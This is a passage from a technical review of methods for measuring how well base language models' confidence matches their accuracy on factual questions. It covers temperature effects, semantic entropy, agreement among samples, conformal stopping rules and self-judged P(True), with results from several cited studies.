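| T = 2, applied to each token | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| T = 2, applied to whole answers | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Lowering the temperature on whole answers would make Jefferson, the most probable of the four, more common, but lowering it on each token makes Jefferson rarer because it favours "James" at the first step. At T = 0, which is greedy decoding, Jefferson never appears and the model gives one of the wrong answers. Raising the temperature makes Jefferson more common than at T = 1. An evaluator who sees only the sample frequencies at T = 0.5 or T = 2 therefore can't recover the original probabilities by reversing the exponent.

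### Why candidates need new scores

At T = 1, if the program excludes no tokens, the share of samples in an answer group approaches the total probability of all the wordings in that group as the number of samples grows. Sampling estimates this total without requiring a list of the wordings. Whether the total matches the chance that the answer is right depends on the model.

At any temperature other than 1, the share of samples that give an answer does not estimate the model's probability for that answer. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated on answers like A in the four-answer example, so that answers it gives a probability of 0.50 are right half the time. Changing the sampling temperature alone would make their agreement score average 0.72 at T = 0.5, which is overconfident by 0.22, and 0.37 at T = 2, which is underconfident by 0.13.

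Pooling samples from several temperatures adds another problem, because the result depends on how many samples the evaluator drew at each temperature. For the same question and model, A's expected share is 0.44 with ten samples at T = 1 and ten at T = 2, but 0.40 with five at T = 1 and fifteen at T = 2.

High or mixed temperatures are still useful for finding candidates, as long as the evaluator discards the sample frequencies and rescores the candidates. The most direct way to rescore them is to place each answer after the original prompt, compute its probability at T = 1, and add up the probabilities of the wordings in each group. This takes one pass through the model per wording, and the total omits any wording that was not sampled. Another way is to have the model judge each candidate.

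A third way is to keep the samples but weight each one by p(y | x) / p_T(y | x), the ratio of its probability at T = 1 to its probability at the temperature used. In the four-answer example at T = 2, each sample of A gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.37 = 1.35 and each sample of D gets 0.60. With many samples, the weighted shares of A and D approach 0.50 and 0.10. For longer answers, the ratios can vary so much that a few samples determine the result.

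Dividing each candidate's probability by the total for the set, as Jiang and colleagues did for multiple-choice questions, assumes the set contains the right answer. If the ten samples had contained only A and B, their scores would rise from 0.50 and 0.25 to 0.67 and 0.33, even though the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to answers outside the set.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues use the answer groups to measure how uncertain the model is about a question as a whole. Their measure, semantic entropy, is

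SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x)

where the sum runs over all meanings *c*. For three groups with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 it is 0.80.

The model could produce meanings that are missing from the samples, so they estimate the sum by averaging −log p(c | x) over the groups found. The average gives each group equal weight, regardless of its number of samples, and comes to 1.42 for the same three groups. This estimate is biased, although they describe it as unbiased, because an unbiased one would weight each group by its share of the samples. Equal weights make rare answers count for more. The score can still rank questions by uncertainty, which is how they used it.

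The experiments used OPT base models with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, without any fine-tuning on the question sets. The main test without documents used 8,000 TriviaQA questions and a prompt with ten solved examples. The model generated ten samples per question to estimate the entropy. The graded answer came from a separate beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers at each step to find a probable string. An answer counted as right if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. The largest model got 50.6% right by this standard.

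Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for length-normalised entropy over strings. Stricter exact-match grading lowered the accuracy to 39.4% but left both AUROC values almost unchanged. Semantic entropy's lead over string entropy grew with model size and the number of samples. In tests with smaller models on CoQA, whose questions come with a passage, increasing the number of samples from ten to twenty brought no significant gain.

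Much of the information about whether the model's answer is right comes from the number of distinct answers it samples. When the 30-billion-parameter model's answer was right, its ten samples contained 1.9 distinct answers on average, and when it was wrong they contained 3.9. This number alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA. Semantic entropy, which also uses the probability of each group of equivalent answers, reached 0.77 on CoQA, so those probabilities mattered more there.

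When Kuhn and colleagues varied the temperature, semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy both separated right answers from wrong ones best at T = 0.5, on TriviaQA and CoQA. They attribute this to a trade-off, since higher temperatures make the samples more varied, which reveals more of the alternative answers, but also less accurate. They add that Kadavath and colleagues, who found entropy an unreliable guide, sampled at T = 1, which probably made entropy look weaker than it is.

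At T = 1.5 on CoQA, many samples were meaningless combinations of words from the passage, and the classifier grouped only 61% of a hand-checked sample correctly, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. Grouping by meaning then made prediction worse, and length-normalised entropy over strings became the better predictor.

These results do not show that 0.5 is the right temperature for an agreement score, because sharpening the probabilities can improve the AUROC while making every confidence too high. The method requires samples from the model's own distribution, which means T = 1. At T = 0.5, the score still indicates errors but no longer estimates the entropy of the model's own answers.

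### Fitting one temperature

If sampled answers agree too often or too rarely, an evaluator can look for a temperature at which their agreement matches their accuracy. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* takes this approach with answers grouped by meaning. It fits one temperature per model and question set by adjusting the probabilities of tokens in the reference answers to about 60,000 questions, and uses another 2,000 questions to choose among the fitted values by Brier score. The model then samples ten answers to each test question, and the confidence is the share of answers in the largest group.

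All three models in the study are instruction-tuned. The row labelled "Base" in its tables refers to a tuned model at T = 1.

| Tuned model | Fitted T, TriviaQA | Calibration error | Fitted T, Natural Questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.26 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.80 | 0.08 | 2.41 | 0.16 |
| Ministral 8B | 1.18 | 0.06 | 1.70 | 0.06 |

Every fitted temperature is above 1, as expected if the tuned models' probabilities were too concentrated. The temperatures are higher for Natural Questions, the harder set, so a temperature fitted on TriviaQA would leave the models overconfident on Natural Questions. If a base model's probabilities were already calibrated, its fitted temperature would be close to 1, but the study did not test this.

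It is hard to say how much the fitting improved calibration. For all three models, the reported errors on both question sets are larger at T = 1 than at T = 0.5, although 1 is closer to every fitted value. If overly concentrated probabilities were the only problem, the errors should be smaller at T = 1. The grading was also lenient, which raises the measured accuracy. The program drew up to four answers from the largest group and counted the response as right if any matched the reference. The number of samples mattered less. For Llama on Natural Questions, calibration improved as the number rose from five to about ten, then levelled off.

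### Using several temperatures

Using one temperature for a whole question set is a compromise if the best temperature differs between questions. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how much it differs. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, and recorded the fraction of samples that were correct.

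Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. If the greedy answer was right, the success rate started at 100% at T = 0 and fell as the temperature rose. If the greedy answer was wrong, the success rate started at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell. The Louisiana example follows the second pattern, because greedy decoding begins with "James" and the model can reach Jefferson only with some randomness. For harder questions, sampling worked well over a narrower range of temperatures, and these ranges overlapped less between questions, though both trends were weak.

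Orly and colleagues then calculated how to divide a fixed number of samples among temperatures to maximize the chance that at least one sample would be right. For some numbers of samples, the best division beat any single fixed temperature by about 10%, but most of this advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature to suit the number of samples. Spreading the samples evenly over all temperatures did only slightly worse than a well-chosen single temperature, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who has no graded questions to tune on.

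The experiments on mixing temperatures mostly used post-trained models and tested them on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice puzzles about what people believe. A model can solve a programming problem in many ways, and a little randomness may help it find one. But if a model has never learned who won an award, no temperature will reliably produce the name. So the gain from mixing temperatures could be smaller for factual questions, but nobody has measured it for base models with few-shot prompts.

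Du and colleagues included a base model, Mistral 7B, in a test on mathematics problems. They took the most common answer among the samples as the final one and looked for the temperature that gave the highest accuracy. The best temperature range was lowest for the base model, higher for its instruction-tuned version and highest for a version fine-tuned on mathematics. For general-purpose models, whether base or instruction-tuned, they suggest temperatures between 0.5 and 0.7. This advice is for majority voting, where the right answer has to be the most common one. A candidate set only has to include the right answer once, so a higher temperature may be better.

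### Sampling until the set is likely to contain a right answer

Quach and colleagues let the number of samples vary with the question, whereas the methods above fix it in advance. They choose the rule for when to stop sampling so that the candidate set contains a correct answer at a rate set beforehand. Their method extends conformal prediction, a statistical technique that outputs a set of possible answers with a guarantee on how often the set includes a correct one. They tested it on TriviaQA with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, a base model, which was given 32 solved examples but no documents or fine-tuning.

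For each question, the program repeats three steps:

1. It samples an answer at T = 1.
2. It discards the answer if its length-normalised probability is too low or if it overlaps too much with one already in the set. Otherwise it adds the answer.
3. It computes a score for the whole set and stops if the score is high enough, or after 20 samples.

The set's score can be the number of samples so far, the highest probability of any answer in the set, or the sum of the answers' probabilities. The evaluator uses graded questions to choose the thresholds that the three steps need, one each for probability, overlap and the set's score.

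Suppose the goal is to miss the right answer on at most 20% of questions. For each combination of thresholds, the evaluator counts the misses on the graded questions and calculates the probability of a count that low or lower if the true miss rate were 20%. With 170 misses in 1,000 questions, the probability is about 0.01, so the combination passes a test at the 5% level. With 190 misses it is about 0.23, so the evaluator rejects the combination even though its observed miss rate is below 20%. The evaluator also corrects for the number of combinations tested, then picks the passing combination that gives small sets and wastes few samples.

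The result is a guarantee of the form

P( P(the set contains a right answer) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the permitted miss rate and δ the risk that the graded questions were unrepresentative by chance. Quach and colleagues set δ to 0.05. Over 100 random divisions of the TriviaQA questions, the average miss rate stayed at or below the target.

The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, because the graded questions correct for that, but a poor model needs larger sets. The method's success is therefore not evidence that LLaMA's probabilities match its accuracy, and the size of the sets is better evidence about the model. Scoring with the answers' probabilities produced sets that were, on average, less than half as large as those from a plain count of samples that kept every duplicate. But a count that discarded duplicates produced sets of similar size, so most of that reduction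 came from removing repeats. The probabilities helped more with deciding when to stop sampling, where a rule based on the most probable answer in the set drew far fewer unnecessary samples.

If 30% of the questions have no right answer among their 20 samples, no stopping rule can bring the miss rate down to 20%, and the method finds no valid thresholds. The guarantee holds only if the new questions come from the same source as the graded ones. It is an average over all questions, so the miss rate may be much higher on one subject than on another. The guarantee still holds if the grader is too strict, as with exact matching, which rejects some right answers and so makes the measured miss rate higher than the true one.

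The guarantee also applies to the set as a whole, not to each answer in it. If a set contains Jefferson, Monroe and Madison and the permitted miss rate is 20%, the method does not give the probability that Jefferson is correct. Judging how far to trust that answer still requires a confidence score for it.

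## Does agreement among samples match how often the answer is right?

Evaluators compute agreement scores in two ways. Some use the share of samples that match the greedy answer, and others use the share that match the most common sampled answer. These are usually the same answer, but not always. Suppose the greedy answer to the Louisiana question is James Monroe, while seven of ten samples give Thomas Jefferson and three give Monroe. The first method assigns Monroe a confidence of 0.3, and the second assigns Jefferson 0.7.

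Either score measures how consistently a model gives an answer, and a model can be consistently wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested two post-trained models on TriviaQA, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, and drew three extra samples for each question. Of the 17 wrong answers it examined, six matched all three extra samples. Perfect calibration allows such errors, as long as they are as common as the scores imply. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model gives an answer with probability 0.8, three more samples will all agree with it 51% of the time, but the answer will be wrong in one case out of five.

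### PaLM with ten samples per question

Cole and colleagues tested the first method, which they call sampling repetition, on the largest PaLM base model (540 billion parameters). Given four solved examples and the question, the model generated a greedy answer and ten samples at T = 0.5. A sample counted as a match only if it was identical to the greedy answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. They used all the TriviaQA evaluation questions but only the Natural Questions that annotators had judged unambiguous, since samples may also disagree because a question has several readings.

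The study compared repetition with two other scores. Likelihood is the plain product of the token probabilities. Diversity depends on how many different answers appear among the samples:

diversity = 1 − (number of distinct answers / number of samples)

| Question set | Score | ECE | AUROC | C@80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (73% right) | Repetition | 0.052 | 0.844 | 88.1 |
| | Diversity | 0.080 | 0.829 | 88.1 |
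| | Likelihood | 0.205 | 0.826 | 87.6 |
| Natural Questions, unambiguous (52% right) | Repetition | 0.103 | 0.830 | 45.4 |
| | Diversity | 0.152 | 0.814 | 44.8 |
| | Likelihood | 0.141 | 0.843 | 44.2 |

Repetition had the lowest calibration error on both sets. On TriviaQA, its confidence differed from accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for likelihood. Much of the likelihood error is probably underconfidence, because the probability of one string leaves out other wordings of the same answer. Cole and colleagues suggest that repetition has a larger advantage on TriviaQA because they did not remove its ambiguous questions. They also had the model judge its own answers, but this separated right answers from wrong ones less well than any of the three scores in the table.

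Repetition ranks answers almost no better than likelihood does, and on Natural Questions likelihood has a slightly higher AUROC. One reason may be that ten samples allow only eleven different scores, so many right and wrong answers tie, while likelihood can take any value. C@80 also depends only on the ranking, and the three scores are within about one point of each other on each set. Drawing ten samples per question therefore helps little if the goal is only to withhold the most doubtful answers, at least when the questions are clear. It is more useful when the score will be read as a probability.

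Diversity is harder to interpret as the probability that an answer is right, because ten identical samples score 0.9 rather than 1, while ten different samples score 0. It also gives every candidate answer to a question the same score.

When repetition was used as the measure of confidence, ECE was twice as high on Natural Questions as on TriviaQA. The calibration of averaged token probabilities worsened much more between the same two datasets, both in Si and colleagues' tests of code-davinci-002 and when Tan and colleagues rescored answers with the Llama base model. Agreement may remain better calibrated on hard questions because a model that is guessing tends to produce different names in different samples, even if most tokens within each name are easy to predict. But the comparison favours PaLM, since the other two studies kept the ambiguous questions.

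### Base models from four families at T = 1

One model from one company is limited evidence about base models in general. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the second kind of agreement score on base models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran more than 650 evaluations on four question sets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K (school mathematics) and OpenMathInstruct (harder mathematics). Some of these evaluations used post-trained models or prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and calibration was not reliable in either case.

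For the factual sets, each evaluation used up to 10,000 questions and followed the same steps for each:

1. The model receives five solved examples and the question, and generates 50 answers at T = 1.
2. The program reduces each answer to a short standard form. It cleans up short answers with simple text rules. If the prompt asked for full sentences, a post-trained model, Qwen3-14B, extracts the core answer, for example by shortening "Seattle, Washington" to "Seattle".
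3. Qwen3-14B judges whether pairs of answers agree, and the program groups them accordingly.
4. The share of samples in the largest group is the confidence. The answer counts as right if it matches the reference answer.

One evaluation on 10,000 questions requires 500,000 sampled answers. Nakkiran and colleagues wanted to find out whether the model's probabilities match its accuracy, and they did not try to reduce the computation enough to make the score practical for everyday use.

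This test measures calibration only for the model's top answer. If a model gives its second choice a probability of 0.2, the test does not show whether such second choices are right 20% of the time. Calibration of every candidate at once is a much stronger property, and Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect it to hold in general. It is also impractical to measure when there are many possible answers.

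To measure the error they used a smoothed version of ECE. Hard bins treat confidences of 0.69 and 0.71 as unrelated if a boundary lies between them. The smoothed version instead takes a weighted average around each point *t* on the confidence scale:

smECE = ∫ | (1/N) Σ_i K(t, c_i) × (a_i − c_i) | dt

Here c_i is the confidence in answer *i*, a_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong, and K is a bell-shaped weight that is largest when c_i is close to *t*. The bell's width was 0.05, which makes the result roughly comparable to an ECE with bins of that width. Smoothing also lets some chance errors at neighbouring confidences cancel, so small differences between this measure and another study's ECE mean little.

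Nearly all the base models that answered without step-by-step reasoning were well calibrated on TriviaQA, SimpleQA and the mathematics problems, with reliability curves close to the diagonal. On OpenMathInstruct, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of only 0.02 to 0.03 when they answered directly.

The SimpleQA result is especially informative because the questions are hard. A calibrated model that gets few questions right must have low confidence on most of them, so its answers must vary widely across samples. Even on this set, the base models' agreement scores stayed close to their accuracy. OpenAI chose questions that its own models got wrong, which should distort the results less for other companies' models, although different models often get the same questions wrong.

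Calibration remained good when Nakkiran and colleagues prompted the model to phrase the same answer in different ways. They did this by varying the sentence structure of the solved examples in the prompts that asked for full sentences. Aichberger and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the probability of the greedy text was a much weaker guide to errors when models answered in sentences.

If the judging model treats two different answers as the same, it makes the largest group too large and the confidence too high. The same leniency can also make it accept a wrong answer as a match for the reference, which raises the measured accuracy. These two effects may partly cancel, so good calibration under one judge does not prove that the judge groups answers correctly.

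### Why a temperature of 0.5 might also work

PaLM's repetition score had an ECE of only 0.05 on TriviaQA at T = 0.5, which is puzzling given these findings. If a base model's agreement scores match its accuracy at T = 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 should raise most leading answers' scores without making the answers more accurate.

Easy questions may explain some of this. Temperature has little effect on an answer that is already nearly certain. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.98 and a single alternative 0.02, at T = 0.5 the first rises only to 0.9996. PaLM got 73% of the TriviaQA questions right, so it was probably nearly certain of many of its answers. The larger error on Natural Questions, where it would have been less certain, fits this explanation.

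Exact matching could hide some of the remaining overconfidence, though neither study tested this. Suppose a model gives Jefferson a total probability of 0.60, split between two wordings, and is right 60% of the time in such cases. Exact matching would count each wording separately, so the model's measured confidence would be lower than its accuracy.

| Answer text | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
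| "Jefferson" (the greedy answer) | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| "Thomas Jefferson" | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| "Monroe" | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "Madison" | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Both wordings of Jefferson together | 0.60 | 0.73 |

With answers grouped by meaning, the score is correct at T = 1 and too high by 0.13 at T = 0.5. With exact matching, it is too low by 0.15 at T = 1 but too high by only 0.05 at T = 0.5. Exact matching lowers the score by leaving out the second wording, and the lower temperature raises it, so the two errors partly cancel. They would cancel to a different degree for other questions, because the variety of a model's wording does not determine the effect of temperature.

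The available evidence neither confirms nor rules out this explanation. Cole and colleagues briefly tried two more flexible ways of matching answers, one based on a classifier for equivalent answers and one on word overlap, but neither meaningfully improved calibration. PaLM may have rarely varied its wording, in which case exact matching missed little agreement. But exact matching may instead have been offsetting the effect of temperature, in which case better matching would not have improved calibration and might have made it worse.

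*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared the two kinds of matching more directly and found no significant overall difference in calibration. Changing the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.9 also had little effect. But the paper studied post-trained reasoning models and used agreement among samples to train a separate model to predict confidence. That model can learn to correct for scores that are regularly too high, so the result is weak evidence about raw agreement scores.

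Results from a smaller PaLM model suggest that the lower temperature did cause overconfidence. With 8 billion parameters, PaLM got only 16.0% of the unambiguous Natural Questions right, and its repetition score had an ECE of 0.162. Underconfidence alone cannot produce an error that large, because assigning zero confidence to every answer would give an ECE of just 0.160, equal to the model's accuracy. The model's scores were not all zero, since they ranked answers with an AUROC of 0.80. So at least some of the error, and probably most of it, was overconfidence.

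Sampling at T = 1 and grouping answers by meaning is the better-supported choice. It worked across many base models and doesn't depend on errors happening to cancel out. The low calibration error at T = 0.5 with exact matching comes from one model family and might not hold for a model that words its answers differently.

### Whether larger models are better calibrated

Kadavath and colleagues found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend for agreement on free-text answers. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, although at least one, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, was poorly calibrated on GSM8K when it had to answer in sentences. Because developers seldom publish full training details, they used a model's accuracy as a stand-in for its scale. Accuracy did not correlate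 with calibration error among base models that answered directly.

The results for PaLM on unambiguous Natural Questions look more mixed.

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE, repetition | AUROC, repetition | C@80, repetition | ECE, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16% | 0.162 | 0.800 | 0.8 | 0.038 |
| 62 billion | 39% | 0.151 | 0.836 | 24.5 | 0.111 |
| 540 billion | 52% | 0.103 | 0.830 | 45.4 | 0.141 |

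Cole and colleagues describe calibration as roughly constant across model sizes. The ECE of repetition falls as the models grow, but the sampling temperature may explain this. Sampling at T = 0.5 raises scores most on questions where the model is unsure, and small models are unsure more often. The same models could show no trend at T = 1.

Likelihood is underconfident instead, and its error is smallest for the smallest model. If likelihood is too low because it leaves out other wordings, its error can't exceed the model's accuracy. A model that is right 16% of the time can then be underconfident by at most 0.16 on average, compared with 0.50 for a model that is right half the time, so the smallest model's lower error doesn't show that its likelihoods better reflect what it knows. Higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence, since a model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident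 by at most 0.10 on average. Comparing the ECE of models with very different accuracy can therefore be misleading.

Multiple choice may favour large models because it also requires the model to match each option to its letter and give each letter the right probability. A small model could have appropriate uncertainty about the facts and still do this badly, for example by favouring (A) regardless of which answer it labels. In free text, it only has to produce varied answers when it lacks the relevant knowledge. This would explain both findings, but nobody has tested it by measuring the same base models in both formats on the same facts.

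Larger models are still much more useful. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM ranked its answers almost as well as the largest PaLM, but someone who required 80% accuracy could use it for less than 1% of the questions, compared with 45% for the largest model. A small base model can be well calibrated because it assigns low confidence to nearly all its answers.

### How few samples distort the score

An evaluator can only estimate a model's probabilities from a limited number of samples. The share of samples in the largest group of matching answers is, on average, higher than the model's true probability of giving that answer, because the evaluator uses the same samples to choose the answer and to estimate its probability.

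Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. Ten samples usually don't split five to five. They may split six to four or seven to three, and the more frequent answer becomes the model's answer. On average, the larger share is about 0.62.

| Samples | Average share of the leading answer | Excess over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
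| 50 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* derives this bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages:

E[ max_k p̂(k) ] ≥ max_k p(k)

where p(k) is the true probability of answer group *k* and p̂(k) its share of the samples. The bias is large when the top answers are close together and almost disappears when one is far ahead. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the larger share in ten samples exceeds 0.8 by less than 0.002 on average. If the model spreads its probability evenly over ten answers, the largest share averages about 0.27, although no answer has a probability above 0.1.

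The bias is therefore largest on hard questions, where a model's answers scatter. With too few samples, a perfectly calibrated base model would look overconfident on SimpleQA. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 samples, which kept the bias small but did not remove it. Because the bias makes models look more confident, it probably doesn't explain why their base models looked well calibrated. However, it could make a slightly underconfident model look better calibrated than it is.

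The semantic-sampling framework removes the bias that comes from choosing and scoring an answer with the same samples. It uses one part of the samples to find the most common answer and the rest to score it. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and each is right that often. Whichever answer is most common in the first part, its share of the remaining samples will on average equal its chance of being right.

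| | All ten samples choose and score | Five choose, five score |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Chance that the chosen answer is right | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Using the same samples to choose an answer and to estimate its probability makes the model look overconfident by 0.10. Choosing the answer from one part of the samples and estimating its probability from the other makes the estimate unbiased, so average confidence equals average accuracy.

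The split score is biased downward as an estimate of the probability of the model's most likely answer, which is 0.6 here. The less likely answer is more common in about a third of five-sample sets, and the score then estimates that answer's probability instead. According to *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, the gap between the top two answers determines whether splitting brings the measured ECE closer to the value that unlimited samples would give. With only two possible answers and ten samples used to choose between them, splitting helps when the gap is below about 0.19. The ordinary score comes closer when the gap is somewhat larger, and the two methods agree when it is very large. These figures are approximations that hold best for large samples. The experiments covered five commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude, so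 they do not show how much the method changes the results for base models.

The repetition score used for PaLM does not have the upward bias. The greedy answer is fixed before sampling, so the share of samples that match it is an unbiased estimate of its probability at the chosen temperature. Sampling noise can still harm calibration. For a perfectly calibrated model whose greedy-answer probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, when all ten samples match the greedy answer, the score is 1 but the answer's true probability averages 0.92, because some of the matches were luck. When none match, the score is 0 but the true probability averages 0.08. Sampling noise alone would give this model an ECE of 0.13 with three samples, 0.09 with five, 0.06 with eight, 0.05 with ten and 0.01 with 50.

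Cole and colleagues measured the effect of the number of samples on the unambiguous Natural Questions.

| Samples | ECE, repetition | AUROC, repetition | C@80, repetition | ECE, diversity | AUROC, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.155 | 0.789 | 43.3 | 0.132 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 0.116 | 0.811 | 45.0 | 0.086 | 0.791 |
| 8 | 0.099 | 0.826 | 45.3 | 0.125 | 0.806 |
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.830 | 45.4 | 0.152 | 0.814 |

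The ECE of repetition fell by about 0.05 between three and ten samples, and smaller chance error could explain the whole drop. At ten samples the ECE was still about 0.10, which is more than chance alone would produce in the imagined model, so the temperature or the strict grading probably contributed.

Diversity's ECE, by contrast, was lowest with five samples and then rose, even though its AUROC kept improving. The score's scale depends on the number of samples, so identical answers get 0.67 with three samples, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. The five-sample scale happened to fit PaLM's accuracy on this question set, and there is no reason to expect that number to work for another model or dataset.

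For selective answering, drawing more than five samples helps little. Going from three samples to five raised the C@80 of repetition by 1.7 points, while going from five to ten added only 0.4.

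## Can a base model judge the plausibility of its own candidate answers?

Counting matching samples ignores what the answers mean. A model may write "James Madison" fairly often after a question about the Louisiana Purchase, yet give a low probability to the claim that Madison is the correct answer, because that fits badly with other things it learned about the period. An evaluator can check for this by asking the model whether each answer is correct. A base model doesn't follow instructions, but it can predict the next token, so the evaluator writes a prompt in which the next token is the verdict.

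### One token for the verdict

Kadavath and colleagues call the resulting confidence P(True). The model first samples an answer at T = 1. The program then places the question and the answer in a new prompt:

```
Question: Which US president bought Louisiana from France?
Proposed answer: James Madison
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

Finally, the program reads the probabilities of the two options as the next token. The usual formula ignores all other tokens:

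P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the model gives A a probability of 0.36 and B 0.54, P(True) is 0.4.

P(True) is the probability of a single token, so it avoids two problems that affect the probability of the answer text. "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" don't split probability between them, so both can score 0.9, and a long answer isn't penalized for its length. Computing P(True) takes only one extra pass through the model.

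Kadavath and colleagues first tested models on answers that people had written. For each multiple-choice question from BIG-Bench, they paired the right answer with one wrong option chosen at random and asked the models about each answer separately. Their 52-billion-parameter base model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its scores were close to 0 or 1.

### Judging its own samples

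The models did less well on their own answers. Kadavath and colleagues tested them on TriviaQA, arithmetic, missing words in stories, school mathematics and programming. Without graded examples from the question set, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5, though in the largest model it still noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones.

The prompt in these runs contained six hand-written examples, three labeled "True" and three labeled "False". A model that continues this pattern will tend to give "True" a probability near 0.5 when it can't tell whether an answer is right, so the prompt may have contributed to the result. The researchers used the first prompt they tried and did not optimize it.

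Calibration improved when the prompt contained 20 examples drawn from the same question set, but AUROC improved much less, as one would expect if the examples mainly show how often answers are right. If 14 of the 20 verdicts are "True", the model can shift all its scores to reflect a 70% rate without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This estimate is rough, since a sample of 20 typically misses a true rate of 70% by about ten percentage points. Someone must also grade the 20 answers first, which isn't necessary for answer probabilities or agreement scores.

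The TriviaQA results for P(True) are shown only in charts. The prompt formats ranked in the same order as on the other tasks, and the Brier score was lowest when the prompt contained 20 examples and also listed other sampled answers to the question. Across the tasks, answers that the 52-billion-parameter model scored above 0.5 were correct far more often than its answers overall, and this difference grew with model size.

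### Showing the model its other samples

For the version with other samples, the model generates five answers at T = 1. The prompt lists all five and then asks about one of them:

```
Question: Which US president bought Louisiana from France?
Here are some brainstormed ideas: Thomas Jefferson
James Madison
Thomas Jefferson
James Monroe
Thomas Jefferson
Possible answer: James Madison
```

The same True or False question follows the list. Kadavath and colleagues found that the list significantly improved P(True) on all the short-answer tasks, including TriviaQA, but helped less with programs and written solutions to mathematics problems.

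The list could help by placing a better answer next to a worse one. It also shows how often the model gave each answer. In the example, Jefferson appears three times and Madison once, so some of the improvement may come from information in the prompt about how often the model's answers agree.

A later study removed duplicates from the list, and the benefit mostly disappeared. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) sampled four answers per question at T = 1, discarded repeats, and had the model judge each remaining answer with or without the others in view. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Ministral-3-3B on three question sets. Showing the other candidates changed the AUROC by at most about 0.03, and lowered it in two of the six comparisons. This fits the idea that repetition matters, but the comparison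 with the earlier work isn't conclusive because GPT-4.1 is a post-trained model and the questions were different.

### Why its own mistakes are harder to spot

Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge answers written by models of every other size. Larger models were better judges. For judges of every size, answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong than answers from larger ones.

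A small model's mistakes are often crude. If it names George Washington as the buyer of Louisiana, a larger model can easily reject the answer. But the larger model gave its own mistakes substantial probability, and whatever made it likely to write "James Madison" may also make "True" likely when the prompt proposes Madison. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that such samples may lie close to the line between what the model accepts and rejects, or that the model may be overconfident about them. A base model also has no explicit way to tell its own text from someone else's, so it can't adjust for having written the answer itself.

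Self-judgement can add only a limited amount because it works best on mistakes the model would seldom make, and those rarely appear among its own samples. A larger base model could judge a smaller one's answers instead, but an evaluator who can run the larger model would usually prefer to use its answers.

### Why PaLM's judgement was worse than a count

Cole and colleagues compared this kind of judgement, which they call self-verification, with counting how many samples match the greedy answer. For self-verification, they gave PaLM's largest model its greedy answer and ten samples, and used the probability of the token "True" as its confidence. The AUROC was 0.712 on the unambiguous Natural Questions and 0.740 on TriviaQA, at least 0.1 lower than with counting. The ECE was 0.242 and 0.199, more than twice as high as with counting. At a required accuracy of 80% on Natural Questions, the model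 could have answered only 9% of the questions using self-verification, compared with 45% using counting.

The prompt contained the same ten samples used for the count, so it included everything needed to compute the better score. PaLM's judgment still ranked answers less well than the count did. A base model may benefit from seeing repeated answers, but it uses them less efficiently than a program that counts them.

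The result looks more negative than the one from Anthropic's models, but the two studies differed in several ways.

| | Anthropic models | PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 52 billion parameters | 540 billion parameters |
| Answer judged | a sample at T = 1 | the greedy answer |
| Samples in view | five at T = 1 | ten at T = 0.5 |
| Graded examples | 20 in the best version | number not stated |
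| Token scored | the letter for "True" | "True" |
| Compared with | other versions of P(True) | counting, diversity and likelihood |

Model size is unlikely to explain PaLM's results, because larger models were better judges in the Anthropic tests and PaLM was ten times larger. A lack of graded examples could explain much of PaLM's calibration error, but it explains the low AUROC less well, because extra examples barely improved AUROC in the Anthropic models.

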